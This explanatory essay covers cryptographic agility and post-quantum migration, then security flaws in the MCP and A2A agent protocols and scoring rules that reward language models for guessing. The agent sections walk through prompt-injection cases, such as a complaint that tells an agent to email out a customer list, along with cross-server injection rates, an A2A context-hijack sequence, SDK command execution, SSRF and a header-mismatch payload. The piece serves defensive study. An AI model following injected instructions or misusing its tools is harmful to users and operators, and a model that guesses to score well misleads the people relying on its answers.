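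Housley therefore wants every protocol to carry identifiers for its algorithms, so that two programs can move to a new one as soon as both support it. The programs also need at least one algorithm in common, so standards make a few mandatory. Housley recommends listing the mandatory algorithms in a separate document, which a working group can update without revising the protocol specification. Some IPsec documents also mark expected changes, using SHOULD+ for an algorithm that will probably become mandatory and MUST− for one that will probably stop being mandatory.

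### The case against choice

In *Cryptographic Agility* (2016), Adam Langley called agility a huge cost. Each extra algorithm needs more code, which brings more bugs, and leaves researchers and testers less time for each one. The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of options. Ten yes-or-no settings allow 1,024 configurations, and twelve allow 4,096.

In *A Cryptographic Evaluation of IPsec* (1999), Niels Ferguson and Bruce Schneier had made a similar complaint about IPsec, which encrypts traffic between networks. They blamed its complexity on a committee that had added options to satisfy everyone, and thought nobody could analyse the result properly. They still considered it the best protocol of its kind at the time.

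Jason Donenfeld designed WireGuard, a newer protocol for the same job, with no choice of algorithms. It always uses Curve25519 to agree on keys, ChaCha20-Poly1305 to encrypt, and BLAKE2s to hash. In the 2017 paper that introduced it, he accepted that if one of these fails, "all endpoints will be required to update". In return, the original Linux version had fewer than 4,000 lines of code, and an attacker cannot make two devices use a weaker algorithm.

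The two camps partly agree. Housley also warns against offering too many algorithms and wants protocols to protect the negotiation from tampering. The camps disagree about how many choices to offer and how to remove old ones.

### A token that names its own algorithm

JSON Web Tokens are a good example of offering the wrong choice. A website gives a user a signed token at login, and the user's browser returns it with each request. The token's header names the algorithm for checking the signature, and one of the permitted names is "none". An attacker could therefore write a token like this:

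```
header:    {"alg": "none"}
content:   {"user": "admin"}
signature: (empty)
```

In 2015, the researcher Tim McLean reported that several libraries accepted the token without checking a signature because the header indicated that there was none to check.

McLean also described a subtler attack on sites that used RS256, an algorithm in which a private key signs tokens and a public key checks them. HS256 uses one secret for both. The attacker changed the header to HS256 and signed the token using the site's public key as the secret. Some libraries passed the key they had to whatever algorithm the header named, so the check succeeded.

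The final standard, published two months later, required every conforming library to implement "none" but forbade accepting unsigned tokens by default. By that rule, the libraries had an implementation flaw, though the standard had made it easy to introduce. The basic mistake was to let the sender of an untrusted message choose how the recipient would check it. Under later guidance, libraries should let the application specify the acceptable algorithms in advance.

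### Twelve years to retire SHA-1

Certificates have carried algorithm identifiers since long before RFC 7696, but replacing the hash function SHA-1 was still slow. A certificate authority, the organisation that vouches for a website's key, signs a hash of the certificate instead of the whole document. If an attacker can make a harmless certificate and a forged one with the same hash, the authority's signature on the first is also valid on the second.

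Finding such a pair for SHA-1 should take about 2⁸⁰ attempts. In 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu showed how to do it in about 2⁶⁹, roughly 2,000 times fewer. A stronger hash, SHA-256, already existed, but authorities kept issuing public SHA-1 certificates until the end of 2015. The major browsers accepted them until 2017, the year researchers published the first actual collision. In 2016, Mozilla made an exception and let the authority Symantec issue a few more for the payment company Worldpay, because thousands of card terminals could not use SHA-256.

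With signatures, the benefit comes from removing the old algorithm. Even after a site moved to SHA-256, an attacker could in principle obtain a forged SHA-1 certificate for it as long as browsers accepted SHA-1 and some authority still signed with it. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, makes the same point about authorities' own keys: adding a new key prepares browsers for the change, but every browser that still trusts the old one remains exposed.

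### Three ways to design the choice

| | Large menu | One suite per version | Short list with removal dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | TLS 1.2, IPsec | WireGuard | TLS 1.3 in web browsers |
| Adding an algorithm | Each side upgrades when it likes | Needs a new protocol version | Each side upgrades when it likes |
| Removing an algorithm | Each operator decides | Operators turn off the old version | Browser makers or standards bodies set a date |
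| Main danger | Downgrades and untested combinations | No alternative ready when a break comes | Old devices stop working on the date |

TLS 1.2 and its predecessors accumulated more than 300 registered cipher suites, because registering a new one took almost no effort, while removing one would have left some users unable to connect. TLS 1.3 replaced the list with a new set of five.

A fixed suite does not entirely avoid negotiation. During a move from version 1 to version 2, many servers must support both, which makes downgrade attacks possible. The move is easiest when one organisation controls both ends, as is often the case with WireGuard. On the web, no one could make billions of browsers and millions of servers change on the same day.

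The short list needs someone who can enforce dates, such as browser makers or NIST, the US standards agency. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at all approved key sizes after 2030. The list must also contain a second algorithm that people already use. Langley advised giving a protocol one joint and keeping it well oiled, because servers tend to mishandle options they have not encountered before.

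### Hybrid key exchange

Instead of choosing between two algorithms, the parties can use both. The most common hybrid on the web, X25519MLKEM768, combines Diffie-Hellman on the elliptic curve Curve25519 with ML-KEM. The latter is one of NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Its security depends on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Each method produces a 32-byte secret, and TLS puts both into its key derivation function (KDF):

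session key = KDF(lattice secret ‖ curve secret, handshake messages)

The symbol ‖ means that one secret follows the other. An attacker who knows only one of them can't compute the key. The main drawback is that the client has to send 1,216 bytes instead of 32.

A hybrid gives real diversity of mechanism, because a discovery about elliptic curves need not affect lattices. It also reverses the effect of a menu. Suppose each algorithm has a 2% chance of being broken in the next decade:

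| Arrangement | What the attacker must break | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One algorithm | That algorithm | 2% |
| A browser that accepts five signature algorithms | Any one of the five | 9.6% |
| A hybrid of two, with independent weaknesses | Both | 0.04% |
| A hybrid of two that always fail together | Both | 2% |

The 9.6% figure also depends on independence. A properly built hybrid is at least as strong as its stronger half, even if the two halves have related weaknesses. The improvement from 2% to 0.04%, however, requires the weaknesses to be independent.

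A large quantum computer could make both halves of the hybrid fail together. It would break the elliptic curve by a method known since 1994, leaving only ML-KEM to protect the connection. In November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that exploits the special structure of the lattices behind ML-KEM. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, describes the algorithm as far from practical, since even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-KEM. But if someone improved the algorithm greatly, the same machine could break both halves.

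CIRG still recommends moving to the post-quantum standards, preferably in hybrids and at the highest security level each application can support. The group also wants NIST to standardise systems based on other mathematics, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

### What the AI companies announced

The December findings are separate from the lattice result. On 2 December, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different principles. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say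 their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that, as of 6 December, nobody had disclosed whether the findings break any algorithm or only weaken it.

The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the agency told them to inventory public-key algorithms, modernise the systems that issue certificates, deal with equipment that cannot be updated, and move to TLS 1.3. In a joint statement with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber director, the NSA said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" but asked industry to upgrade quickly. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed this in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition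 to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

The NSA had told operators to look for elliptic curves other than the large P-384 and P-521, but had not included RSA. Valsorda, who maintains the Go language's cryptography code, soon concluded from this that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and Curve25519, were probably broken or much weaker than expected (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). Hurst was more cautious, because the NSA's older guidance already preferred P-384 and large RSA keys.

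Google then provided stronger evidence on 3 December, when its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. As Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?*, Chrome will continue to trust authorities with 2,048-bit RSA keys, although NIST rates P-256 as equal in strength to 3,072-bit RSA. Dropping P-256 while keeping 2,048-bit RSA makes sense if P-256 has become the weaker of the two. Mozilla's cryptographers had not been told the findings, but *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026) quotes them as assuming an "immediate but narrow threat" from well-funded states to valuable targets.

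*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves could be at risk. The evidence against 256-bit curves is good but circumstantial, and there is much less against RSA.

### What correct software can and cannot do

If P-256 is weak, so is every program that relies on it, however well written. The 2018 TLS 1.3 standard requires every conforming program to support P-256 unless an application standard specifies otherwise. The two parties to a connection can avoid any weakness in P-256 by choosing another method, but a program that removed P-256 completely could violate the standard.

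Software that already supports the X25519MLKEM768 hybrid is in a better position, because ML-KEM still keeps new traffic secret from eavesdroppers if Curve25519 fails. The NSA previously opposed hybrids for its own systems but now permits this one. Valsorda attributes the change to the urgency and to the hybrid's wide availability. No update can protect already recorded traffic that relied only on a broken curve.

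An attacker who can forge a server's signature can still impersonate the server and complete a valid hybrid handshake with the victim, so certificates have to change as well.

Donenfeld accepted in 2017 that WireGuard's original protocol would have no other key exchange to select if Curve25519 failed. Users who had set up the optional pre-shared key would keep some protection, because the protocol mixes that key into the session keys. Everyone else would need a new version or an additional system. TLS users could switch to another key exchange that most browsers already support, which is a strong argument for some form of agility.

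### How far has the migration got?

Key exchange is well ahead of signatures in the move to post-quantum cryptography. Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human web traffic reaching it used post-quantum encryption. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, reports that most browsers and web servers now support the post-quantum key-exchange standard ML-KEM, as do Signal, iMessage and OpenSSH. The post-quantum signature standard ML-DSA is only beginning to appear in software. Google expects a new kind of post-quantum certificate to become available early in 2027.

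Chrome's deadline is an interim step, since a quantum computer would also break P-384 and RSA. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counted 340 authority certificates with P-256 keys, belonging to eight of the 43 organisations Chrome trusts. About 23% of all unexpired website certificates depend on them. Google's authority accounts for roughly two-thirds of those, so much of the work falls to Google itself. This suggests that the company takes the threat seriously.

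Hurst, who founded that authority, explains that it chose P-256 because its engineers were preparing for quantum computers. These would break P-256 and P-384 alike, so the larger curve seemed only to slow connections. The engineers had not planned for an ordinary mathematical advance that might affect the smaller curve first. Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, had used P-384 and does not need to change.

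Chrome has allowed 102 days for this, compared with 12 years for SHA-1. The schedule is realistic because browsers already accept the replacements and nearly all the affected certificates will expire before the deadline. But a 90-day certificate issued by a P-256 authority after 15 December would still be valid when Chrome stopped accepting it, so these authorities have less than two weeks to switch.

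Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Governments have set later dates. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a June executive order gives US agencies until 2030 to change key exchange on their most important systems, 2031 to change signatures on those systems, and 2035 to finish. Otto gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal transition. Britain wants its most important migration work done by 1 January 2031.

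Moving too fast also has risks. The day before the NSA's warning, Ryan wrote about the lattice result and argued that people already using ML-KEM were more likely to lose data through a hurried change than through the new algorithm. That remains good advice for them, but it doesn't apply to connections that rely on a 256-bit curve alone.

Cryptography is hardest to change in hardware. Most computers contain a chip called a TPM that can hold the keys proving a device's identity, and Garrett notes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA, which is much slower on these chips. A weak key in a TPM might still be safer than a strong key on a disk, if breaking P-256 costs more than the tens of thousands of dollars needed to extract a key from the chip. The cost of breaking P-256 is not yet publicly known. Hurst suggests that buyers of new equipment ask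 vendors to demonstrate how they would change the algorithm that checks their firmware. If the change requires replacing the circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product.

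## What flaws do AI systems share through a common interface?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, and other software carries them out. Two open standards now connect many agents to other systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another. Competing companies build products to the same specifications, so a weakness in either one can affect all of their products.

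### What MCP and A2A standardise

Before MCP, developers had to write a separate connector for each pair of AI application and tool, so ten applications and twenty tools could need 200 connectors. With a common standard, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 30. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it a few months later, and Anthropic donated it to the Linux Foundation in December 2025. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code for building on the standard. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of users is probably far smaller.

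An MCP client is part of the application the user sees. It connects to servers, which are programs that offer tools for tasks such as reading files or querying a database. The model reads the servers' descriptions of their tools and chooses one, the client sends the request, and the result goes back to the model. A feature called sampling also let a server send the client a prompt to run through the user's model.

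A2A connects agents that may belong to different organisations. An agent publishes an Agent Card, which lists its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent reads the card, logs in and sends a task, but can't see how the first agent does the work. According to Lotfi and colleagues, Google introduced A2A in April 2025 with the support of more than 50 companies and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. This support is weak evidence of use, so it is hard to tell how many agents depend on A2A.

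### Instructions and data in one channel

A language model reads the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results as one sequence of text. Markers can show where each part begins, but the same network processes all of it. Training only makes the model more likely to follow instructions in some parts than in others. In a prompt injection attack, the model follows instructions that an attacker has put in a document or tool result.

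For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a customer's complaint. The complaint contains an instruction to email the customer list to an outside address. If the model treats that instruction as part of its task, it calls the email tool. The attacker has not broken into anything, and every MCP message is valid.

The TLS renegotiation attack also mixed text from two sources, but a change to TLS stopped it. Prompt injection is harder to stop by changing a protocol, because the mixing happens in the model's input after the protocol has delivered every message correctly.

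A company that changes its model supplier still sends instructions and data through a single channel, though the new model may resist attacks better. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) found that injection through sampling succeeded 58.3% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 71.4% against GPT-4o and 72.1% against Llama 3.1 70B.

If those results were independent, an attack would beat all three models about 30% of the time and at least one of them about 97% of the time. The 30% is the risk for a system that acts only when all three models agree, and the 97% is the risk for a company whose three agents can all read the same secret. If the models tend to fall for the same attacks, the 30% is too low and the 97% is too high.

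### How much does MCP add?

Maloyan and Namiot also tried to measure the effect of MCP itself. They ran 847 attack scenarios on agents that used MCP and compared the results with those for agents that called equivalent tools directly, keeping the malicious text and prompting method the same.

| Attack | Without MCP | With MCP | Increase in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
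| Malicious text in a document | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 | 53% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 | 83% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 | 211% |
| Sampling | Not possible | 67.2% | | |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 | 100% |

The paper's headline claim is that MCP increases attack success by "23–41%". Those figures are percentage points, and the range excludes the smallest increase, 16.6 points. The relative increases are between 53% and 211%.

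The biggest increase came when the attacker controlled one server and used its output to misuse another. MCP sets no boundary between servers, so their results all reach the same model. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when the compromised server was the only one, and 78.3% of the time when it was one of five. Getting tools from five suppliers therefore gives an attacker who compromises one of them more tools to misuse.

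It is less clear why malicious text in a document works so much better through MCP, because an agent that calls tools directly also shows their results to the model. The three models date from 2024, so the attack success rates are a poor guide to the rates for current models. The difference between the two columns may have changed less, but confirming that would require repeating the test.

Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension called AttestMCP. Servers would prove with signed certificates which functions they may use, clients would label each prompt with its origin, and users would approve any transfer of data between servers. They report that this reduces overall attack success to 12.4%, which looks optimistic. That figure includes an 8.7% success rate for attacks that spread between servers, but elsewhere in the paper, 8.7% is the rate when all transfers between servers are blocked,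 a setting in which agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks. With user approval, AttestMCP's default, the rate was 31.7% and agents completed 87.4% of tasks. Users who approve every request out of habit would get even less protection.

Most of the attacks that still worked used malicious text in documents the agent had good reason to read. Maloyan and Namiot accept that no protocol can solve this.

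### Eleven flaws in A2A

In September 2026, Lotfi and colleagues published A2ABreak, a method for finding a different kind of weakness, in which the specification omits a rule that agents need. It uses language models to turn the specification's prose into a finite-state machine, which maps the possible states of an interaction and the steps between them.

The models first extracted 929 statements from the specification and checked them against the original text. Only 283 described a state or a step, such as a task pausing to ask for more information. Most of the others listed the fields a message may contain. After removing duplicates, Lotfi and colleagues had a map of 37 states and the 76 transitions between them. A model then searched the map for steps that lacked a permission check or could happen in a dangerous order. For each suspected flaw, another stage traced the attack through the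 map and looked for an existing rule that would prevent it. One complete run cost about $41.

Five runs of A2ABreak's search produced 17 candidate flaws, and the automatic check rejected one. The researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand and found that one was a duplicate and existing rules prevented four. Excluding the duplicate, 11 of 15 were real flaws, a precision of 73.3%. Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with the share of real flaws found, so this score is correct only if A2ABreak missed none. The number it missed is unknown because the researchers reviewed only its own candidates.

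For comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, given only the specification and asked for attacks, suggested nine in two runs. All nine failed the same checks, mostly because the model had overlooked a rule that already prohibited the attack. The same model did much of A2ABreak's analysis, so the improvement came from the map and the checking, not from a more capable model. Nine candidates are a small sample, though, and a newer model might do better unaided.

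#### Entering someone else's conversation

One of the 11 flaws concerns contexts, which A2A uses to group related tasks so that an agent can use what it learned in earlier ones. Suppose two customers, A and B, both have accounts with a supplier's agent.

1. Customer A's agent discusses an order in context X and reveals that A would pay up to $90,000.
2. Customer B learns the identifier X.
3. B's agent logs in normally and sends a message that names context X but no existing task.
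4. The supplier's agent checks only that the task and the context belong together. The message names no task, so it passes, and the supplier's agent starts a new task in context X.
5. The supplier's agent answers B using A's conversation, and may reveal the $90,000 limit. B's message also stays in the history, where it can influence the answers that A receives later.

Every step complies with the specification, which requires permission checks for tasks but has no such rule for contexts. B must know X, which is hard to guess if identifiers are long and random. But identifiers often end up in logs and messages, so systems should not rely on them as passwords.

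Lotfi and colleagues propose that servers record who created each context and refuse access to anyone else unless the owner has shared it. The specification lets servers accept a context identifier from a client but does not seem to require them to, so a supplier could probably add this check now and still conform. That makes the lack of a check a permitted flaw, and customers of a supplier that added the check would be safe from it.

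#### Losing track of who asked

Another flaw, which is harder to avoid, arises when agents pass tasks along a chain. A user gives agent A a task, A passes part of it to agent B, and B passes part of that to agent C. If C needs a password for an outside service, its request travels back through B and A to the user. The request does not identify C or list the agents in between, so the user sees only a request from A. If B is malicious, it can keep a copy of the password when passing it to C and reuse it later.

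A2A has no standard field for the original user or the chain of agents, so no agent can repair this flaw alone. The specification comes close to requiring this flaw, and replacing any one agent with another company's would not remove it. Lotfi and colleagues suggest a signed record that travels with the task, along with credentials that only the intended agent can use.

They built formal models of three of the flaws, including these two. Each model produced an attack under A2A's existing protections and stopped producing it once they added the missing rule. They reported these two flaws to A2A's steering committee and are working with it on repairs.

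### Commands in four MCP software kits

An MCP client can start a server on the user's own computer by passing a command, such as `python myapp.py`, to an SDK function that runs it. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that when applications let outsiders choose the command, the SDK ran whatever it received. If the program was not an MCP server, the SDK reported an error only after running it.

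OX found this behaviour in the official kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust, and ran its own commands on six live platforms. LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, was one of the affected programs and had more than 915 installations open to the Internet. An attacker could send one of them a command without logging in. Another platform, Letta, offered only remote connections on its website, but its server accepted a local command if someone altered the request.

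OX called this a design flaw in MCP that exposed up to 200,000 servers. OX says Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected and that developers were responsible for checking input. OX sells protection against this problem, so it has a reason to describe it as large and systemic, although its attacks on the six platforms did work.

The specification is not the main cause. The function is meant to start programs, and an application that always runs the same safe command conforms to MCP. The attack also requires an application to pass a stranger's input to the function, which happens outside the protocol. For applications that install local servers with one click, MCP's *Security Best Practices* already requires the client to show the user the exact command and get approval. OX proposes changing the SDKs, not the messages that clients and servers exchange.

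The problem therefore lies partly in the reference code, which made a dangerous mistake easy, and partly in the applications that made the mistake. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, passed the same function on to its users. The four kits provided no useful diversity because all four behaved the same way by design. The "none" option in JSON Web Tokens had made mistakes easy in much the same way.

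OX Security suggested two repairs. Developers could set a list of permitted commands, or they could be required to write `allow_unsafe_command_execution=True` before running anything else. The second would take almost no work to add and would warn developers as they write the code, so it is worth adding even if Anthropic is right about who should check input.

A list of allowed commands is easier to get around. Flowise, another tool for building agents, already had one, but OX used the `-c` option of npx, a program on the list, to run a different command. Neither repair clearly covers Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. Injected text led Windsurf's agent to add a malicious command to its own MCP settings file, and the editor ran it without asking the user.

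### The same request forgery in five servers

Some MCP servers fetch web pages for an agent. An attacker who injects instructions into something the agent reads may be able to make the server fetch from an address inside the company's network that the attacker cannot reach directly. This attack is called server-side request forgery. A common target is 169.254.169.254, an address from which many cloud computers can obtain login credentials. A server that checks the requested address only once is still vulnerable, because an acceptable website can redirect it to an internal address, or the website's DNS record can change between the check and the request.

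Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang each repaired this flaw in their own servers. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, Google's software cleaned up the parameters it received but did not safely control redirects. JPMorgan's server had one document-fetching tool that checked each address against a list of approved sites and another that fetched any address. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the error did not come from Amazon's code.

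Syed Anas Mohiuddin found all five cases. In May 2026, Mohiuddin had predicted that if the flaw was structural, teams with no code in common would all produce it. The cases fit that prediction, but without a count of the servers that lacked the flaw, they don't show how common it is. They also could have occurred without a fault in the specification. As Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts, separate teams also fail together on hard inputs, such as a web address that changes its destination.

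This is a repeated implementation mistake. A server can check every address, including redirects, and still conform to the specification. The mistake is older than MCP, and Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* calls such flaws "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging".

MCP may still make the mistake more likely, because developers can easily assume that a request from a logged-in client is safe when an attacker may have influenced the model that wrote it. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a June draft, went further and argued that MCP had no binding security requirements. The July 2026 specification has several. For example, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers to check the Origin header, which shows what website a request came from. But the official advice on request forgery concerns addresses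 that clients and login servers fetch while a user logs in. It does not cover tools that fetch an address for an agent, which is where these five teams made the mistake.

Operators can protect themselves without waiting for better advice by blocking the server's computer from reaching internal addresses it doesn't need. This works against the flaw in any vendor's server.

### The July 2026 revision as a repair

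The July revision was mainly meant to make MCP run well on ordinary web infrastructure, but it also affected some of the weaknesses that researchers had found. It deprecated sampling, the feature with the highest attack success rate (67.2%) in Maloyan and Namiot's tests. *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) gives complexity and low adoption as the main reasons, with better security as an additional benefit. Few clients supported sampling, so the 67.2% rate probably applied to few users.

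Deprecation does not turn the feature off. *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) sets a minimum of twelve months before removal. The maintainers can shorten this to 90 days if a feature has a published or actively exploited vulnerability that nobody can contain any other way. According to the Model Context Protocol list of deprecated features, sampling can be removed no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. That revision does not have to remove it, and an SDK can go on supporting older revisions.

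A year is short compared with the 12 years it took to retire SHA-1, and MCP's developers have a date to plan around. Until that date, a server can still submit a prompt to a client that supports sampling. The Model Context Protocol documentation for the Python SDK explains that the new revision removes the separate sampling request but lets a server put the same request inside its reply to a tool call. The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate adds that servers may now make requests only while they are handling a client's request. This stops a server from sending prompts at any time, but a malicious server can still send one when the agent uses one of its tools.

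#### A header that repeats the message

Another change created a new risk. Companies often place a gateway in front of their servers to direct traffic or block certain requests. Before July, a gateway had to read the whole body of an MCP message to find out which tool the client wanted. Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Header Standardization for Streamable HTTP Transport* (2026) therefore made clients copy the method and the tool's name into headers. An attacker can make the two disagree:

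```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_weather

{"method": "tools/call", "params": {"name": "delete_files"}}
```

If a message names `delete_files` only in its body, a gateway that blocks that tool but reads only the header lines lets the message through, and a server that reads only the body deletes the files. The protocol makes this parser differential possible by putting the same information in both the header and the body. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri warned about it in *The New MCP Specification* before the final release.

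The specification requires any server that processes the body to reject the message if the two differ. This is a good rule, and testers can check for it by sending mismatched messages, much as researchers scanned for Heartbleed. But it applies only to the new revision. An attacker can label a message with an older version, under which the server need not compare the two, or leave the version out if the server supports very old clients. This downgrade attack doesn't require interfering with anyone else's connection.

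The specification says gateways that rely on these headers SHOULD reject older versions, but does not require it. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, tells operators to add this check immediately. Körbächer also notes that clients encode names that contain unusual characters, so a gateway rule for "São Paulo" never matches unless the gateway decodes the header first.

The server's comparison can also fail if the body names the tool twice, because the code that checks the header might use the first name while the code that runs the tool uses the second. A server avoids this mismatch, which resembles the one in ruby-saml, by reading the body once for both steps.

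#### State without sessions

The revision also removed sessions, so attackers can no longer take over a user's MCP session by stealing its identifier. A server that needs to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now gives the client an identifier called a handle, which the model includes in later requests. Körbächer notes that the handle passes through the model's input, where injected text might cause the model to reveal it.

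This resembles the context flaw in A2A, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP) guidance has the rule that A2A lacked. Under that guidance, servers MUST NOT treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and SHOULD tie each handle to the user who received it. Zavodchik and colleagues argue that the revision leaves more of these protections to individual developers. Customers can then benefit from choosing a more careful supplier, but the five request-forgery cases suggest that many suppliers will forget the same check.

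## Do AI models trained to a common standard share its flaws?

AI models can share a flaw without sharing an interface, because their developers may have trained them in the same way. Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers then adjust the model to follow instructions and answer well, often by rewarding answers that people or automatic graders prefer. If a law required every developer to train to one standard, a mistake in that standard might appear in every model, as WEP's short IV appeared in every Wi-Fi device.

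### What would count as a training standard?

No document controls how developers train models in the way that an RFC controls TLS. Several things could partly fill that role:

- a common objective, such as predicting the next word
- preference data, which records the answers that people liked better
- the scoring rules of benchmarks, the public tests on which developers compare models
- a written statement of how models should behave
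- a safety test that every model must pass before release

OpenAI and Anthropic publish different statements of desired behaviour, so developers today mostly share methods, data and benchmarks. Of these, benchmarks are the most like a specification, because their scoring rules are exact and anyone can work out what they reward.

### A scoring rule that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest candidate for a design flaw. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Pretraining makes some of these errors likely, because a model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, from a general pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know"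 instead, but most benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined gave credit only for correct answers, so admitting ignorance scored no better than being wrong.

Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, guessing earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, and the model should abstain. For a model with probability p of being right and a penalty L for errors:

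average score from answering = p − L(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is 75% when L is 3. With no penalty, even a 1% chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed how this rule could discourage a developer from reducing errors. They gave four models 4,326 short factual questions, then added a simple check: the model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the scores they report with and without a penalty of 1.

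| Model | Correct without check | Correct with check | Wrong without check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three models and a third from Claude, but all four would have dropped on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

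This is a permitted flaw. A developer can still release a model that abstains and accept a lower score, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-mini, which scored slightly below the older o4-mini on accuracy but made far fewer errors. As with selfish mining, the problem is in what the rules reward. It is less clear whether the flaw passes the strict test, because accuracy benchmarks do measure what they are meant to measure. The flaw conflicts with the developers' own goals. Under OpenAI's guidance, for instance, no answer is better than a wrong one.

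### Objections and later tests

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that better scoring cannot solve the problem because a language model cannot detect when it lacks a basis for an answer. The consistency check is evidence against the strongest form of this claim, since comparing a model's repeated answers can flag some errors, though it misses many.

A more serious weakness is that the argument shows what a developer who wants a high score should do, but not that benchmarks made any particular model guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues did not experimentally separate the effect of incentives from that of ignorance.

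Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to penalise errors and to state the penalty in each question. When they did this, the four models abstained more as the penalty rose. But without the consistency check, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

Smaller models may not respond to the penalty at all. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below a threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. The models were responding to the wording rather than the threshold, since raising the threshold from 50% to 90% with that line in place lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

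Moon also told the models how likely an answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037.

Training for the new rule is difficult too. One model that Moon trained on examples with stated thresholds did not consistently follow thresholds it had not seen. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports a similar failure by an earlier team and proposes a training method to correct it. The scoring rule may therefore be easier to fix than the models. A programmer who adds a check to a TLS client knows it will run, but a developer who changes a training target has to test whether the model learned it.

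### Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
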